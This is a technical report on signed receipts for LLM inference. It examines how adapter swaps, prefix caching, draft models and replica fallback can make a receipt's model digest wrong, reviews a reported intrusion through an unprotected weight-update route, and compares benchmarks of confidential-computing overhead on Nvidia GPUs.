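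If the connection breaks, the client has part of a response and no receipt that matches it. The missing part might have reversed the meaning, as when a medical answer ends with an exception. AEX limits this problem by letting the server sign checkpoints during the stream. Suppose the server signs a checkpoint after every eight chunks of a 32-chunk response, and the connection fails after chunk 21. The client can verify chunks 1 to 16 and detect that the response is incomplete, but it can't verify the last five chunks it received. More frequent checkpoints would leave fewer chunks unverified, but each would require another signature.

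Checkpoints work only if the stream reaches the client unchanged. A gateway that redacts names or regroups the chunks changes the stream, so the server's checkpoints no longer apply. Guan therefore forbids combining checkpoints with receipts for edited output, and clients behind such a gateway have to wait for the end of the stream.

### Whether to record the sampling settings

AIR has no claim for sampling settings, so if the operator changes one for a single request, neither the request hash nor the manifest shows it. AEX can cover such a change with its hash of the effective request, which may also include defaults the server filled in.

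A recorded temperature is only as trustworthy as the software that recorded it. If an operator's ordinary server records a false temperature, a reader can rarely detect this from the response, because a model that produces a text at 0.7 could nearly always produce the same text at 1.0.

The record is more useful if someone can repeat the computation exactly. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system in which the request fixes the software container, GPU type, driver, decoding policy and seed. Rerunning the request in the same environment gives a byte-identical output. If the record gave a false temperature, a rerun using it would usually produce different text. This check requires software built for exact repetition, the same type of GPU and access to the weights, which most production services do not offer their clients.

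### Can a receipt count if the suspect signs it?

The server signs the receipt, but the server's operator is the one whose honesty is in question. Figuera (2026) raises this objection to AI agent logs in *Notarized Agents*, because whoever runs the agent usually also produces the log and can change it before the agent's owner sees it. Several projects already sign records of agents' actions, but Figuera finds that most keep the signing key on the operator's side. Chueayen notes that in regulated industries, too, the party being questioned about an AI decision often wrote the record of it.

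Figuera proposes that outside services sign instead of the agent's operator. When an agent calls a service such as an airline's booking system, the service signs a receipt of what it received and publishes an encrypted copy in a public log. The airline received the request directly and does not depend on the operator, so its record is credible evidence.

This works for an agent's actions but not for the model's computation. The model server itself receives the prompt, and no outsider observes the computation on the GPU. A gateway such as AEX's can record the text that goes in and out, but it can't detect which adapter produced the output.

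On attested servers, a program inside the TEE, not the operator, signs the receipt with a key that the operator never holds. The operator can't alter that program without changing its measurement, so the signature is evidence of what a known program did. In effect, the attested code is a witness that was present when the response was produced and that the operator doesn't control.

This reply is sound only under certain conditions. Tsyrulnikov lists the honesty of the signing software as an assumption and states that AIR does not protect against a malicious signer. At least four things have to be true:

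- The operator cannot extract the keys. This is a demanding condition because the suspect has the machine in its own building, and attacks such as TEE.fail need only cheap equipment. An operator with the hardware's attestation key could produce quotes for a program that never ran.
- The client gets the expected measurement from somewhere other than the server. Phala warns that its checks establish that a reviewed release is running only if the client has its own independent list of approved releases.
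- The operator cannot steer the program through its inputs. The environment file in Meta's service, which could have loaded extra code after measurement, would have broken this condition. *Is private inference real yet?*, an audit of services that promise private inference, examined the closely related question of whether operators can affect how prompts are handled. It found that the inputs Tinfoil's operator controls stay away from the path that prompts take. For another service, the attestation contained too little to verify even the code.
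- The program that signs is the program that runs the model. When an attested gateway signs, the reply covers the gateway only. As Phala puts it, an entry in its receipt is an assertion by the gateway, and an independent check requires evidence from the model's server.

If any of these fails, the receipt proves about as much as an AEX signature without a TEE. It still commits the operator to a statement, but the client must trust the operator about which model ran.

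The keys also have to stay secret after the response. Chueayen points out that if a signing key leaks years later, nobody can tell old receipts from backdated forgeries. Figuera addresses this by judging a receipt by when a public log recorded it, not by the date inside it, because a thief can backdate a receipt but cannot insert it into last year's log. Rotating the receipt keys also helps if the server erases each old key.

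## Keeping the record right when adapters and weights change at runtime

The server in the running example hashes adapter A when loading it and copies the digest, D_A, into every receipt. The receipts are correct only while the GPU applies A. Production servers load, drop and replace adapters while they answer requests, and some can replace the base weights too, so a stored digest can become wrong without any attack.

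### How one server runs many adapters

vLLM and SGLang, another open-source server program, let each request choose its own adapter. vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* explains that the client puts the adapter's name in the `model` field, as if it were a separate model. SGLang's *LoRA Serving* describes batches in which every request can use a different adapter or none, with up to eight adapters per batch by default. For request i with adapter a, an adapted layer computes:

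output_i = W x_i + s_a B_a A_a x_i

x_i is the layer's input. The GPU multiplies by W for the whole batch, then adds the small adapter term separately for each request. One batch can therefore contain some responses that need D_A and others that need D_B, so the server has no single current digest to sign.

Both programs also accept commands to load and unload adapters while they run. vLLM can load an adapter without a command. When a request contains an unfamiliar adapter name, a plugin looks for that name in a local directory, cloud storage or a Hugging Face repository, and vLLM loads the first match. According to the documentation, runtime loading is a security risk and should be used only in an isolated, fully trusted environment.

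The same name can refer to different weights over time. vLLM's `load_inplace` option lets an operator replace an adapter's weights while keeping its name. This is common in reinforcement learning, where training keeps producing new versions. An example in SGLang's documentation unloads a rank-4 adapter called `lora0` and loads an unrelated rank-256 text-to-SQL adapter under the same name.

### When the name, the file and the memory disagree

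The simplest way to fill in a receipt, hashing the file that matches the adapter name in the request, can give the wrong digest. According to the vLLM source code, the server loads an adapter only if the adapter's ID is not already listed as loaded or the operator has asked for an in-place reload. If the operator copies B's files over A's and does nothing else, the GPU keeps using A from memory while the receipts contain D_B. The server switches to B only after it has dropped A to make room and a later request makes it read the files again. No command triggers this switch, so a log of commands would not show when it happened.

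Saving the digest under the adapter's name at first load can cause the opposite error. If an in-place reload doesn't update the saved value, the receipts contain D_A while B is running.

Adapter IDs are no more reliable than names. According to a comment in vLLM's code, every adapter must have a unique ID, but vLLM does not enforce this. Under the loading rule above, if a custom plugin gave A and B the same ID, requests for B would run with A while A stayed loaded. vLLM's sample plugin derives the ID from the name, so a new version of an adapter with the same name also gets the same ID.

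The adapter in the request may also differ from the one the server applies. Some models that accept audio come with an adapter for it, and vLLM can apply that adapter automatically whenever a request includes audio, even if the client asked for the base model. If a request includes two kinds of input that each have a default adapter, vLLM applies neither. The server described in Modular's *LoRA adapters* has adapter support off by default and, while it is off, ignores any adapter settings in a request, so a client that asks for adapter B could get an answer from the base model. The digest in a receipt therefore has to come from the code that selects the weights for the GPU, not from the request.

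The options set when an adapter is loaded can affect the output as much as the adapter file does. For mixture-of-experts models, which divide some layers into many smaller networks, vLLM can accept adapters in two layouts and relies on the operator to declare the right one. A wrong declaration puts the adapter's weights in the wrong places, and the model produces garbage without an error even though the file's hash is correct. The manifest should record the declared layout next to the adapter's hash.

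### A swap while requests are in flight

Suppose a server starts with adapter A under the name `assistant`, and the operator replaces it with B in place at 10:00:02. Four clients each request a 128-token response, which takes 1.45 seconds at *OpenPcc's* speed of 88 tokens per second. According to vLLM's documentation, an in-place reload does not interrupt ongoing inference, but the page doesn't specify which weights an unfinished response uses afterwards. The timeline assumes that B applies from the next token onward, leaves out the time to read the prompt, and gives times in seconds after 10:00:00.

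| Request | Admitted | Ends | Weights used after an in-place swap | Digest from boot | Digest read at the end | Digest fixed at admission | Digest fixed at admission, and A kept until its requests end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.45 | A | D_A, true | D_A, true | D_A, true | D_A, true |
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.45 | A for 88 tokens, B for 40 | D_A, false | D_B, false | D_A, false | D_A, true |
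| 3 | 1.90, starts at 2.10 | 3.55 | B | D_A, false | D_B, true | D_A, false | D_A, true |
| 4 | 3.00 | 4.45 | B | D_A, false | D_B, true | D_B, true | D_B, true |

With a boot-time digest, only the first receipt is true, and every later one will be false until the server restarts or the operator restores A. Reading the digest at the end of each request gives three true receipts here, but the receipt for request 1 would have been false if the swap had come between the last token and the signature.

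If the server only records the digest at admission, two of the four receipts are true, fewer than when it reads the digest at the end. Request 3 waited in a queue during the swap, so the server recorded D_A and then ran B. All four receipts are true only if the server also keeps A in memory and uses it to finish every request admitted under D_A.

If a server swaps adapters in place while it is generating a response, no digest is correct for that response. Tsyrulnikov defines the model hash in an AIR receipt as covering the artifacts used for the inference, so the server should withhold the receipt or run the request again.

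A server without enough memory for both adapters can at least detect when a response was computed with a mixture of them. It increments a counter at every swap and reads the counter when computation starts and again after the last token. If the values match, it signs the digest it read at the start. Comparing the digests from the start and end instead would miss a swap from adapter A to B and back.

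If the operator publishes its swap times, clients can make a rougher check by using the finishing time and duration in each AIR receipt to find inferences that overlapped a swap. This check is precise only to the nearest second and depends on the server having recorded both values correctly.

### Cached attention state from another adapter

The table attributes request 4 entirely to B, which assumes that the server processed the whole prompt with B. Servers usually try to avoid processing a whole prompt by reusing earlier results. For every token in a prompt, each attention layer computes keys and values, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. The server stores these in a key-value (KV) cache. With prefix caching, a request that begins with the same text as an earlier one reuses the keys and values stored for that text. They depend on the weights, and both example adapters change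 every attention matrix, so keys and values computed with A are wrong for B.

vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* gives the rule that keeps adapters apart. vLLM divides the prompt into blocks of tokens and stores each full block under this key:

block key = hash(key of the previous block, tokens in this block, extra values)

The extra values include the adapter's ID. If A and B have different IDs, they get different keys for the same prompt, and neither can reuse the other's blocks.

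An in-place reload undermines this protection because it keeps the same ID. Suppose every request to `assistant` starts with the same 1,600-token system prompt and each block contains 16 tokens. Unless the server clears the cache during the swap, request 4 will match 100 blocks computed with A, and B will process only the customer's question. Neither D_A nor D_B describes that response. The old blocks could stay cached for a long time, because vLLM evicts the least recently used blocks first and requests keep reusing a popular system prompt.

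This scenario follows from vLLM's documented rules and is not a reported bug. vLLM may well clear the cache, but its pages on adapters and caching don't document this, so an operator should test whether it does before relying on the receipts. SGLang's page on adapters gives no rule for cache keys.

The manifest should also include vLLM's choice of hash function for cache keys among the server flags. Before version 0.11, vLLM did not guarantee that different blocks would get different keys. It now uses SHA-256 by default, but the operator can choose a faster, non-cryptographic hash. With that option, a collision could in principle give a request the cached state of another prompt or adapter.

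A base model and its adapters can sometimes share cached state correctly. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model* (2025) describes a modified vLLM that does this deliberately, using Activated LoRA, a type of adapter that changes the weights only for tokens after a certain point in the text. The keys and values before that point are the same as the base model's, so the adapter can safely reuse them. A receipt for a response produced this way is accurate as long as the manifest records the type of adapter.

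### Draft models

With speculative decoding, the draft model's effect on the response depends on the server's rule for accepting proposed tokens. Let p(x) be the main model's probability for token x, and q(x) the draft model's. Under the standard rule, the server accepts a proposed x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). After a rejection, it draws a token from the distribution proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)).

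Suppose the main model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3, while the draft model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The draft model proposes "yes" 90% of the time and the server accepts 7 in 9 of those proposals, so 70% of outputs are an accepted "yes". The server accepts every proposed "no", which accounts for another 10%. In the remaining 20% of cases, it rejects "yes" and must choose "no", the only token that the main model gives a higher probability than the draft model does. The outputs are therefore 70% "yes" and 30% "no", matching the main model's probabilities. Under this rule, a different draft model changes the speed and perhaps the particular text, but not the distribution of responses.

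Some servers use a looser rule to accept more proposals. If the server accepted any proposed token that had a probability of at least 0.2 under the main model, it would accept both words every time. The outputs would then match the draft model's probabilities, 90% "yes" and 10% "no". The manifest therefore needs to include the acceptance rule as well as the draft model's hash.

### Fallback to another replica

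Large services run several copies, or replicas, of a server behind a router. If one is overloaded or fails, the router sends the request to another, which may still have an older version of the adapter under the same name. The replica that ran the model should therefore put its own digest in the receipt and sign it with its own key. If the router signed for all the replicas, the receipt would only show which version each one was supposed to have.

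A failure halfway through a response is harder to record. Suppose a replica with A produces 60 tokens and crashes. The router then sends the prompt and those 60 tokens to a replica with B, which writes the rest. If the second replica signs the combined text with D_B, the receipt is false for the first 60 tokens. To avoid this, the second replica can either sign only the tokens it generated or start again from the original prompt.

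Some systems split every response between machines even when nothing fails. Prefill workers process the prompt, and decode workers generate the answer from the resulting keys and values. NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters*, which covers its Dynamo serving software, tells operators using this setup with vLLM to load the adapter on both groups. If an update has reached only the decode workers, B generates an answer from A's keys and values. The prefill worker should send its manifest digest with the keys and values, over a channel between attested machines, and the decode worker should reject them if the digest differs from its own. An AIR receipt doesn't cover this exchange, since the format leaves pipelines to a later version.

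### An open weight-update route inside a TEE

NEAR AI, a company that runs open models inside TEEs, reported that in November 2026 an attacker used a flaw in SGLang to run code on one of its inference servers (NEAR AI, 2026). On 8 November, the attacker could have observed requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. The attacker also downloaded account details for about 100 users from another internal system, and data from 18 AI agents that ran outside the TEE. NEAR AI explained that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host, but not from vulnerabilities in the software inside the protected environment.

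NEAR AI's report does not identify the vulnerable part of SGLang, but *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) traces the flaw to the route for updating a running model's weights. The route should have required an administrator's password, but NEAR AI's configuration never set one. Miller places the intrusion between 6 and 8 November.

Evidence collected at boot could reveal the vulnerability, because the configuration files were public and anyone could compare them with the attestation evidence. The company teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI, did so. According to Miller, its reviews noted in August that SGLang's control routes had no password, and in September that only NEAR AI's own proxy stood between those routes and outside requests. The quote was evidence that the server had started with this configuration, but neither it nor a new quote could show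 whether anyone later used those routes to break in.

Neither account reports that the intruder changed any weights. But anyone who can reach an open weight-update route can replace the model, and the digest taken at boot will then no longer match it. Having measured code recompute the digest at every update would reveal the replacement. This would not help against an intruder who can already run code in the server program, because they could also change the digest or send false text to be signed. Keeping the receipt key in a separate protected process would limit the damage, because the intruder could then obtain false receipts only while they had access to the server program.

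After a break-in like this one, a service that issues receipts would have to revoke the receipt key and tell clients which receipts to distrust, which depends on the dates and the affected software. The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) reported on 10 November that NEAR AI had not named the affected SGLang versions or given the flaw a standard identifier, so clients of other services that run SGLang could not tell from the announcement which server measurements to stop accepting.

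### Rules for the server and what they cost

The operator should name each adapter version by its digest, for example `assistant-2ea6904f` for the combination behind D_B. The loading code checks the full digest every time it reads the files and rejects them if it doesn't match. With vLLM's sample plugin, a new name also produces a new ID, and therefore new cache keys. However, clients have to change the name in their programs to get an improved version. To avoid this, an operator can keep `assistant` as an alias that attested code translates into a digest when it admits a request. Clients then get updates automatically, but can only learn which version they used from the receipt.

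The server should use the same weights and adapter for a request from admission until the response ends. For the example adapters, this takes another 336 MB and one of SGLang's eight adapter slots during a swap. A response that filled the 32,768-token context at 88 tokens per second would keep the old adapter loaded for about six minutes. A second copy of the base weights takes 16 GB. If the model nearly fills its GPUs, there is no room for that copy, so the operator has to stop admitting requests to a replica, wait for the current ones to finish and swap the weights while it is idle. If a version is dangerous and must be removed immediately, the server should cut off unfinished responses instead of completing them with other weights. Reinforcement learning can replace adapters too often for any of this to be practical, so training should use separate servers that don't issue receipts.

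Cache keys should include the manifest digest. vLLM accepts an optional `cache_salt` with each request and mixes it into the first block's key. Each later key depends on the one before it, so the salt affects them all. Attested code could hash the client's original request for the receipt, then set the salt to a hash of the manifest digest and any salt the client sent. Each new version then starts with an empty cache, so its first request has to process the 1,600-token system prompt again. Including the digest also prevents the cache sharing that Activated LoRA allows, unless the keys for the shared part use the base model's digest. Modular instead requires operators to turn prefix caching off when they use adapters, so the server processes the system prompt again for every request.

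The safest policy is to leave weight-update routes out of the measured software. vLLM allows adapters to be loaded at runtime only if the operator sets an environment variable, and the measured image must lock that setting so the host cannot change it later. Every new adapter then requires a restart, which takes about 29 seconds to hash the 16 GB base model on one core, plus the time to load the model and obtain a new quote.

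An operator that needs faster updates can keep a route open if it requires authentication and measured code handles every change. That code hashes the new weights before they go into use, identifies them by the new digest and logs the change. If a training program sends base weights directly to GPU memory, there is no file to hash, so the server needs something like Gan and Ghodsi's GPU hashing. On TDX, the code can also add each change to RTMR3, a register that Tsyrulnikov says the workload itself commonly extends. Later quotes then cover the history of changes as well as the startup software. But two servers that made the same two changes in opposite orders will have different register values, and a client needs the full log to check either one.

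## Latency and throughput costs of confidential GPU inference

When an operator signs receipts on attested hardware, the GPU's confidential mode slows every response, attestation takes a second or two each time the server renews its evidence, and signing each receipt takes less than a millisecond. Most published benchmarks measure only the slowdown from confidential mode, so an operator has to combine several studies to work out the total overhead.

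### Where the time goes

The GPU's calculations run at almost full speed in confidential mode. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) timed large matrix multiplications on Nvidia's B300 at 99.8% of their normal speed. A hardware firewall protects the weights in the GPU's memory, so the GPU doesn't have to decrypt them each time it uses them. The slowdown comes from communication between the GPU and the confidential VM.

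An ordinary GPU reads data directly from the VM's memory. In confidential mode, the CPU first encrypts the data and copies it to a shared staging area called the bounce buffer. The GPU then fetches the data and decrypts it. Results return the same way. On the B300, the extra steps cut the transfer rate to the GPU from 55.5 to 11.3 GB per second.

Generating text moves little data, so the lower transfer rate matters less than the number of separate operations. For every token, the CPU may send the GPU hundreds of commands to run kernels, the small programs that do a GPU's calculations, and then read back the chosen token. Confidential mode adds a fixed delay to each command and makes the server wait for each copy between the CPU and GPU to finish. Normally, the server prepares the next token's calculations while the copy runs. Without that overlap, the GPU may sit idle until the CPU catches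 up.

When a model is split across several GPUs, they exchange partial results after every layer. Nvidia's Blackwell generation (B200 and B300) encrypts these exchanges, unlike Hopper (H100 and H200). *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) found that confidential mode added 10 to 15 microseconds to each small exchange on Blackwell and 9 to 13 microseconds on Hopper, so encryption is probably not the main cause of the delay. On Blackwell, confidential mode also disables a feature that lets the switch between the GPUs add up their results, so the GPUs must do this themselves.

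### The B200 study

Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the most tightly controlled comparison, in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They ran each workload twice on one host with eight B200 GPUs, using the same GPUs, disks and model files. They changed only the GPU's confidential setting and the type of VM (TDX or ordinary), and rebooted between runs. An early run without these controls showed a 16% loss on a workload where the real loss was 2%.

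Confidential mode reduced throughput by 1% to 3% on a well-configured server and by 30% to 40% with stock software. To find the reason for the gap, the researchers wrote a test program that sends commands to the GPU without any serving software. Submitting one kernel took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode, compared with 3.45 normally, but waiting for the GPU to finish took no longer.

The program then imitated one decode step, which produces the next token for each request in a batch. It used a 36-layer model with eight requests, which takes about 181 kernel submissions per step. The CPU either submitted the kernels one at a time or recorded the whole step as a CUDA graph, a sequence of GPU operations it can start with a single command.

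| How the CPU submits the step | Normal mode | Confidential mode | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kernel at a time | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs | 2.41 |
| One CUDA graph | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs | 1.04 |

The calculations are the same in both rows, so nearly all of the slowdown comes from the number of submissions. Asad and Grunseid sum this up in a formula:

added time per step = kernel submissions per step × 12 microseconds

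For 181 submissions, the formula gives 2.2 milliseconds, but the test program slowed down by 3.7 milliseconds, or about 20 microseconds per submission, so the formula gives a lower bound. The delay also grows with the number of GPUs. In a VM with all eight, each submission took about 31 microseconds.

Real servers can't always record a whole step as one graph. vLLM splits its graph at every attention layer and still makes about 185 submissions per step. With a 9-billion-parameter model, its throughput fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. Each step took 2.28 milliseconds longer, which is close to what the formula predicts.

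Yin and Wang explain vLLM's losses differently. In their tests on a B300, a 27-billion-parameter model lost 26% of its throughput. They traced almost all of this loss to one operation, in which vLLM allocates new memory and copies a small list from it to the GPU. Each copy took 1,389 microseconds instead of 32. The two teams used different models, GPUs and measuring tools, so both explanations may be right for their setups. Either way, the delay comes from many small operations between the CPU and the GPU, and an operator can reduce their number.

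The largest losses in the B200 study came from data copies that blocked the server's scheduler. With SGLang as shipped, confidential mode reduced the throughput of an 8-billion-parameter model serving 64 requests by 38.9%, raised the time to first token from 259 to 409 milliseconds, and lowered the share of time the GPU was busy from 74% to 57%. Moving the copies to a separate thread let the scheduler keep working and cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as without confidential mode.

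With this and other patches, a 72-billion-parameter model lost at most 0.6% with 1 to 32 simultaneous requests, though one combination of long prompts and long answers lost 6.5%. The drop from 39% to under 1% somewhat overstates the patches' effect, because the patched test used a much larger model. A larger model takes longer per step, so a fixed delay is a smaller share of the total. The time per token before and after the patch is better evidence.

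When a model runs on several GPUs, some of the loss remains after patching. With 2,048-token answers, MiniMax-M2.7, a 229-billion-parameter model, lost 1.5% on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. With 256-token answers, the loss on eight GPUs was 14.4%, because the GPUs exchange most data while processing the prompt, and a short answer leaves little time to spread that delay over. An operator that serves short answers from a model split across eight GPUs could therefore lose much more than the 1% to 3% in the study's summary.

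Asad and Grunseid did not measure attestation or the time to start a confidential VM. They ran each configuration once, except for a few important cases, and the eight-GPU tests had noise of about two percentage points. They work at Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing, so they have an interest in showing that the losses are avoidable.

Nvidia, which has the same interest, reports somewhat higher losses. Its post *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* gives 1.0% to 7.5% for a 397-billion-parameter model on B300s with similar patches. The post advertises 98% of normal performance, but only two of its 14 configurations reached that. It lists time to first token as a metric collected but gives no figures for it.

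### Results from other GPUs

The first benchmarks on Hopper showed small performance losses even without special patches. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, measured a 6.85% loss for Llama 3.1 8B on an H100 with one request at a time. Time to first token rose by 19%, which was less than 5 milliseconds. A 70-billion-parameter model lost almost nothing, but it ran in a compressed format that produced only 2.5 tokens per second. Each token therefore took about 400 milliseconds, so a few extra milliseconds made little difference.

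In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) found similar losses of 4.4% to 7.5% on an H100. They compared two types of rented machine, so small differences in hardware may have affected the result. They also ran models entirely on CPUs protected by TDX, with losses under 10% on a single processor. For a 7-billion-parameter model, a confidential GPU cost up to twice as much per token as a confidential CPU at small batch sizes, and the costs became equal at a batch size of 128. An operator with a small model and few users might therefore use only CPUs, and its clients would then have no GPU evidence to check.

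Two studies from 2026 found larger losses on the same GPU generation. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested two models on Google Cloud. In confidential mode, time to first token rose by 21.8% for Mistral-7B at 10 requests per second and by 27.8% for Qwen3-30B-A3B at five requests per second. Throughput fell by 15.0% and 17.5%, respectively, relative to normal throughput. The paper gives these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it calculates them relative to confidential throughput.

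A server that keeps up with a fixed rate of requests should have the same throughput in both modes, so the confidential server was probably overloaded in these tests. Its TTFT would then include time that requests spent in a queue, which can make the comparison misleading. In a second test with 32 simultaneous requests, Qwen3-30B-A3B took 20.8 seconds to produce a first token in confidential mode and 2.9 seconds in normal mode, because only the confidential server had reached its limit. At 40 requests, with both servers near their limits, the difference was only 9.7%. Wang and colleagues did not profile the server, so they can't say which operations caused the losses. They also left Secure Boot off, so a fully secured machine might perform differently.

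*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports throughput overheads for Llama 3.1 8B on an H200 that fall from 62.8% to 35.0% as the batch grows from 1 to 64. These percentages again seem to be relative to confidential throughput, which would make the losses from normal throughput about 39% and 26%. Those losses fit the measured time between tokens much better, since it rose by at most 73.9%. The loss from normal throughput can't be 62.8%, because that would have raised the time between tokens by about 170%.

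The table gives every loss relative to normal throughput.

| Study | GPUs | Model and server | Load | Throughput loss | TTFT change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B, stock SGLang | 64 requests | 38.9% | +58% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Nemotron-3-Super 120B, SGLang without overlapping copies | 64 requests | 1.7% | +2% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, patched SGLang | 1 to 32 requests | under 1% | no figure |
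| Asad and Grunseid | 4 B200 | MiniMax-M2.7, patched SGLang | 32 requests | 1.5% | no figure |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | MiniMax-M2.7, patched SGLang | 32 requests | 2.8% to 3.6% | no figure |
| NVIDIA | B300 | Qwen3.5-397B, patched SGLang | 4 to 256 requests | 1.0% to 7.5% | no figure |
| Yin and Wang | 1 B300 | Qwen3.6-27B, stock vLLM | 128 requests | 26% | no figure |
| Verma and Drean | 1 B300 | Gemma 4 31B, stock vLLM | 8 requests, short to long | 22% to 11% | no figure |
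| Schambach and colleagues | 1 H200 | Llama 3.1 8B, TensorRT-LLM | batch of 1 to 64 | about 39% to 26% | +38% to +11% (one request, short to long prompt) |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Mistral-7B | 10 requests per second | 15.0% | +21.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 requests per second | 17.5% | +27.8% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | 1 H100 | Llama 2 7B, vLLM | small to large batches | 7.5% to 4.4% | no figure |
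| Zhu and colleagues | 1 H100 | Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM | 1 request | 6.85% | +19% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 1 H200 | Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM | 1 request | 8.8% | +21% |

### Why the losses range from under 1% to 39%

Most of the delay is a fixed amount per step, so the percentage overhead falls as steps get longer, as they do with large batches, long prompts and large models. Faster hardware and software shorten steps, which raises the percentage even when the delay stays the same.

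Two teams measured losses of 9% and 39% for the same model on an H200 with one request at a time, probably because a similar delay per token matters more when tokens are generated faster. In the 2024 tests, which found the 9% loss, each token took 7.5 milliseconds normally and 0.73 milliseconds more in confidential mode. Schambach and colleagues, who found the 39% loss, used 8-bit weights and TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's optimised server software, which should be considerably faster. If a token took 2.5 milliseconds, an extra 0.73 would increase the time by 29%. Yin and Wang saw the same effect on two Blackwell GPUs, with a loss of about 10% on the slower RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on the B300 for the same workload.

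The server's settings matter just as much. By default, vLLM copies each result back while preparing the next step. When Yin and Wang turned off this overlap with a single flag, confidential throughput on the B300 rose from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, but throughput without confidential mode fell from 4,522 to 4,153. An operator who moves a well-tuned server into a confidential VM unchanged can therefore end up with the slower setting.

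Speculative decoding is another optimisation to retest, because it adds exchanges between the CPU and GPU. Verma and Drean found that it roughly tripled the overhead on one Blackwell GPU, from 21–26% to about 70%. They also found that in the worst case for stock vLLM, a large model split across eight B300s and serving a single short request, the time between tokens rose by 118%. With server software that Nvidia had adapted to confidential mode, the increase could be as low as 1%.

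Tuning also changes the manifest digest or the server's measurement, so the operator should finish tuning before publishing reference values. Otherwise, clients will reject receipts from a server that was only tuned to run faster.

### Loading an adapter

Once an adapter is in GPU memory, confidential mode adds no special cost for using it. Loading it takes longer, because its matrices have to cross the encrypted link. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB per second for large transfers, which gives:

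- one adapter: 0.336 GB ÷ 10 GB/s ≈ 34 milliseconds
- base weights: 16 GB ÷ 10 GB/s = 1.6 seconds

At the normal rate of about 55 GB per second, the adapter would take 6 milliseconds.

The real time is probably longer, since an adapter consists of many small matrices. If the base model has the same shape as Llama 3 8B, with 32 layers and seven adapted matrices in each, the adapter has 448 matrices, two for each adapted matrix, with an average size of about 0.75 MB. Yin and Wang estimate that each transfer to the GPU takes roughly 330 microseconds to set up, so copying the matrices separately would add about 150 milliseconds. The server could avoid most of this delay by packing them into a few large transfers.

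Model-loading software can transfer data far more slowly than the link allows. vLLM's default loader took 287 seconds to load a 59 GiB model on a B300, or 0.22 GB per second. Yin and Wang cut the load time to 8.4 seconds by preparing several encrypted channels in advance and using them in parallel. The example adapter would take about 1.5 seconds to load at the default loader's rate.

Hashing a new adapter takes about 0.6 seconds on one CPU core, which is longer than the transfer to the GPU takes with a reasonable loader. If the server keeps the hashed copy in the VM's protected memory, it can move the adapter in and out of the GPU as needed, and each reload requires only the transfer. Confidential mode leaves slightly less GPU memory available because it reserves about 700 MB on a B200, which is enough to hold two such adapters.

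A reload may also delay responses that don't use the adapter. Yin and Wang tested a server that moved 1.1 GiB of cached attention state back to the GPU for each request. In confidential mode, time to first token rose from 405 to 935 milliseconds because these large transfers competed with the small copies needed for every token. Turning off overlapping copies reduced it to 413 milliseconds. An adapter is less than a third the size of those transfers, but a server that continually reloads adapters could have the same problem.

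### A budget for one response

The budget below is for a 128-token response from an 8-billion-parameter model on an H100. At *OpenPcc*'s speeds, the response takes 1.45 seconds when the server handles one request at a time and 2.13 seconds when it handles 64. For confidential mode, the budget uses the losses Zhu and colleagues reported for Llama 3.1 8B, which were 6.85% with one request and 3.22% at full load. The server renews its attestation token every five minutes, which takes 2,032 milliseconds. It also restarts once a day and hashes the base model and one adapter, which takes about 29.6 seconds.

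| Cost per response | One request a minute | One response after another | 64 responses at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential mode | 100 ms | 100 ms | 69 ms |
| Attestation, spread over five minutes | 406 ms | 11 ms | 0.2 ms |
| Hashing the model, spread over a day | 21 ms | 0.5 ms | 0.01 ms |
| Hashing the request and response, and signing the receipt | 0.5 ms | 0.5 ms | 0.5 ms |
| Total | about 528 ms | about 112 ms | about 70 ms |

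Confidential mode accounts for about 90% or more of the total overhead on a server with steady traffic. On a nearly idle server, attestation adds the most overhead because only five responses share each attestation token. The two are equal at about 20 responses per token, or one response every 15 seconds. Users don't have to wait for attestation if the gateway renews tokens early. They also don't have to wait for the model's hash, because the server computes it before accepting requests.

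The first row is also the least certain. A 1% loss, as on a well-patched server, would add about 15 milliseconds to the 1.45-second response, not much more than attestation adds. The 15% loss that Wang and colleagues found would add about 220 milliseconds. The difference between a well-tuned and a poorly tuned server is therefore larger than all the other overheads combined, unless traffic is very light. Wang and colleagues suggest keeping 15% to 25% spare capacity on a similar H100 server.

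Attestation times also vary. Schambach and colleagues attested a TDX machine and its H200 in 1.16 seconds. They ran the verifier on the same host, which removed network delays, and did not check Intel's signature because their processor was a pre-production model. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) timed TDX attestation without a GPU at about 0.05 seconds on Google Cloud and 1.1 seconds on a locally run machine. On a host as slow as that local machine, the CPU's quote alone could account for half of *OpenPcc*'s two seconds. But halving or doubling the attestation time would change the total for a busy server by only a fraction of a millisecond.

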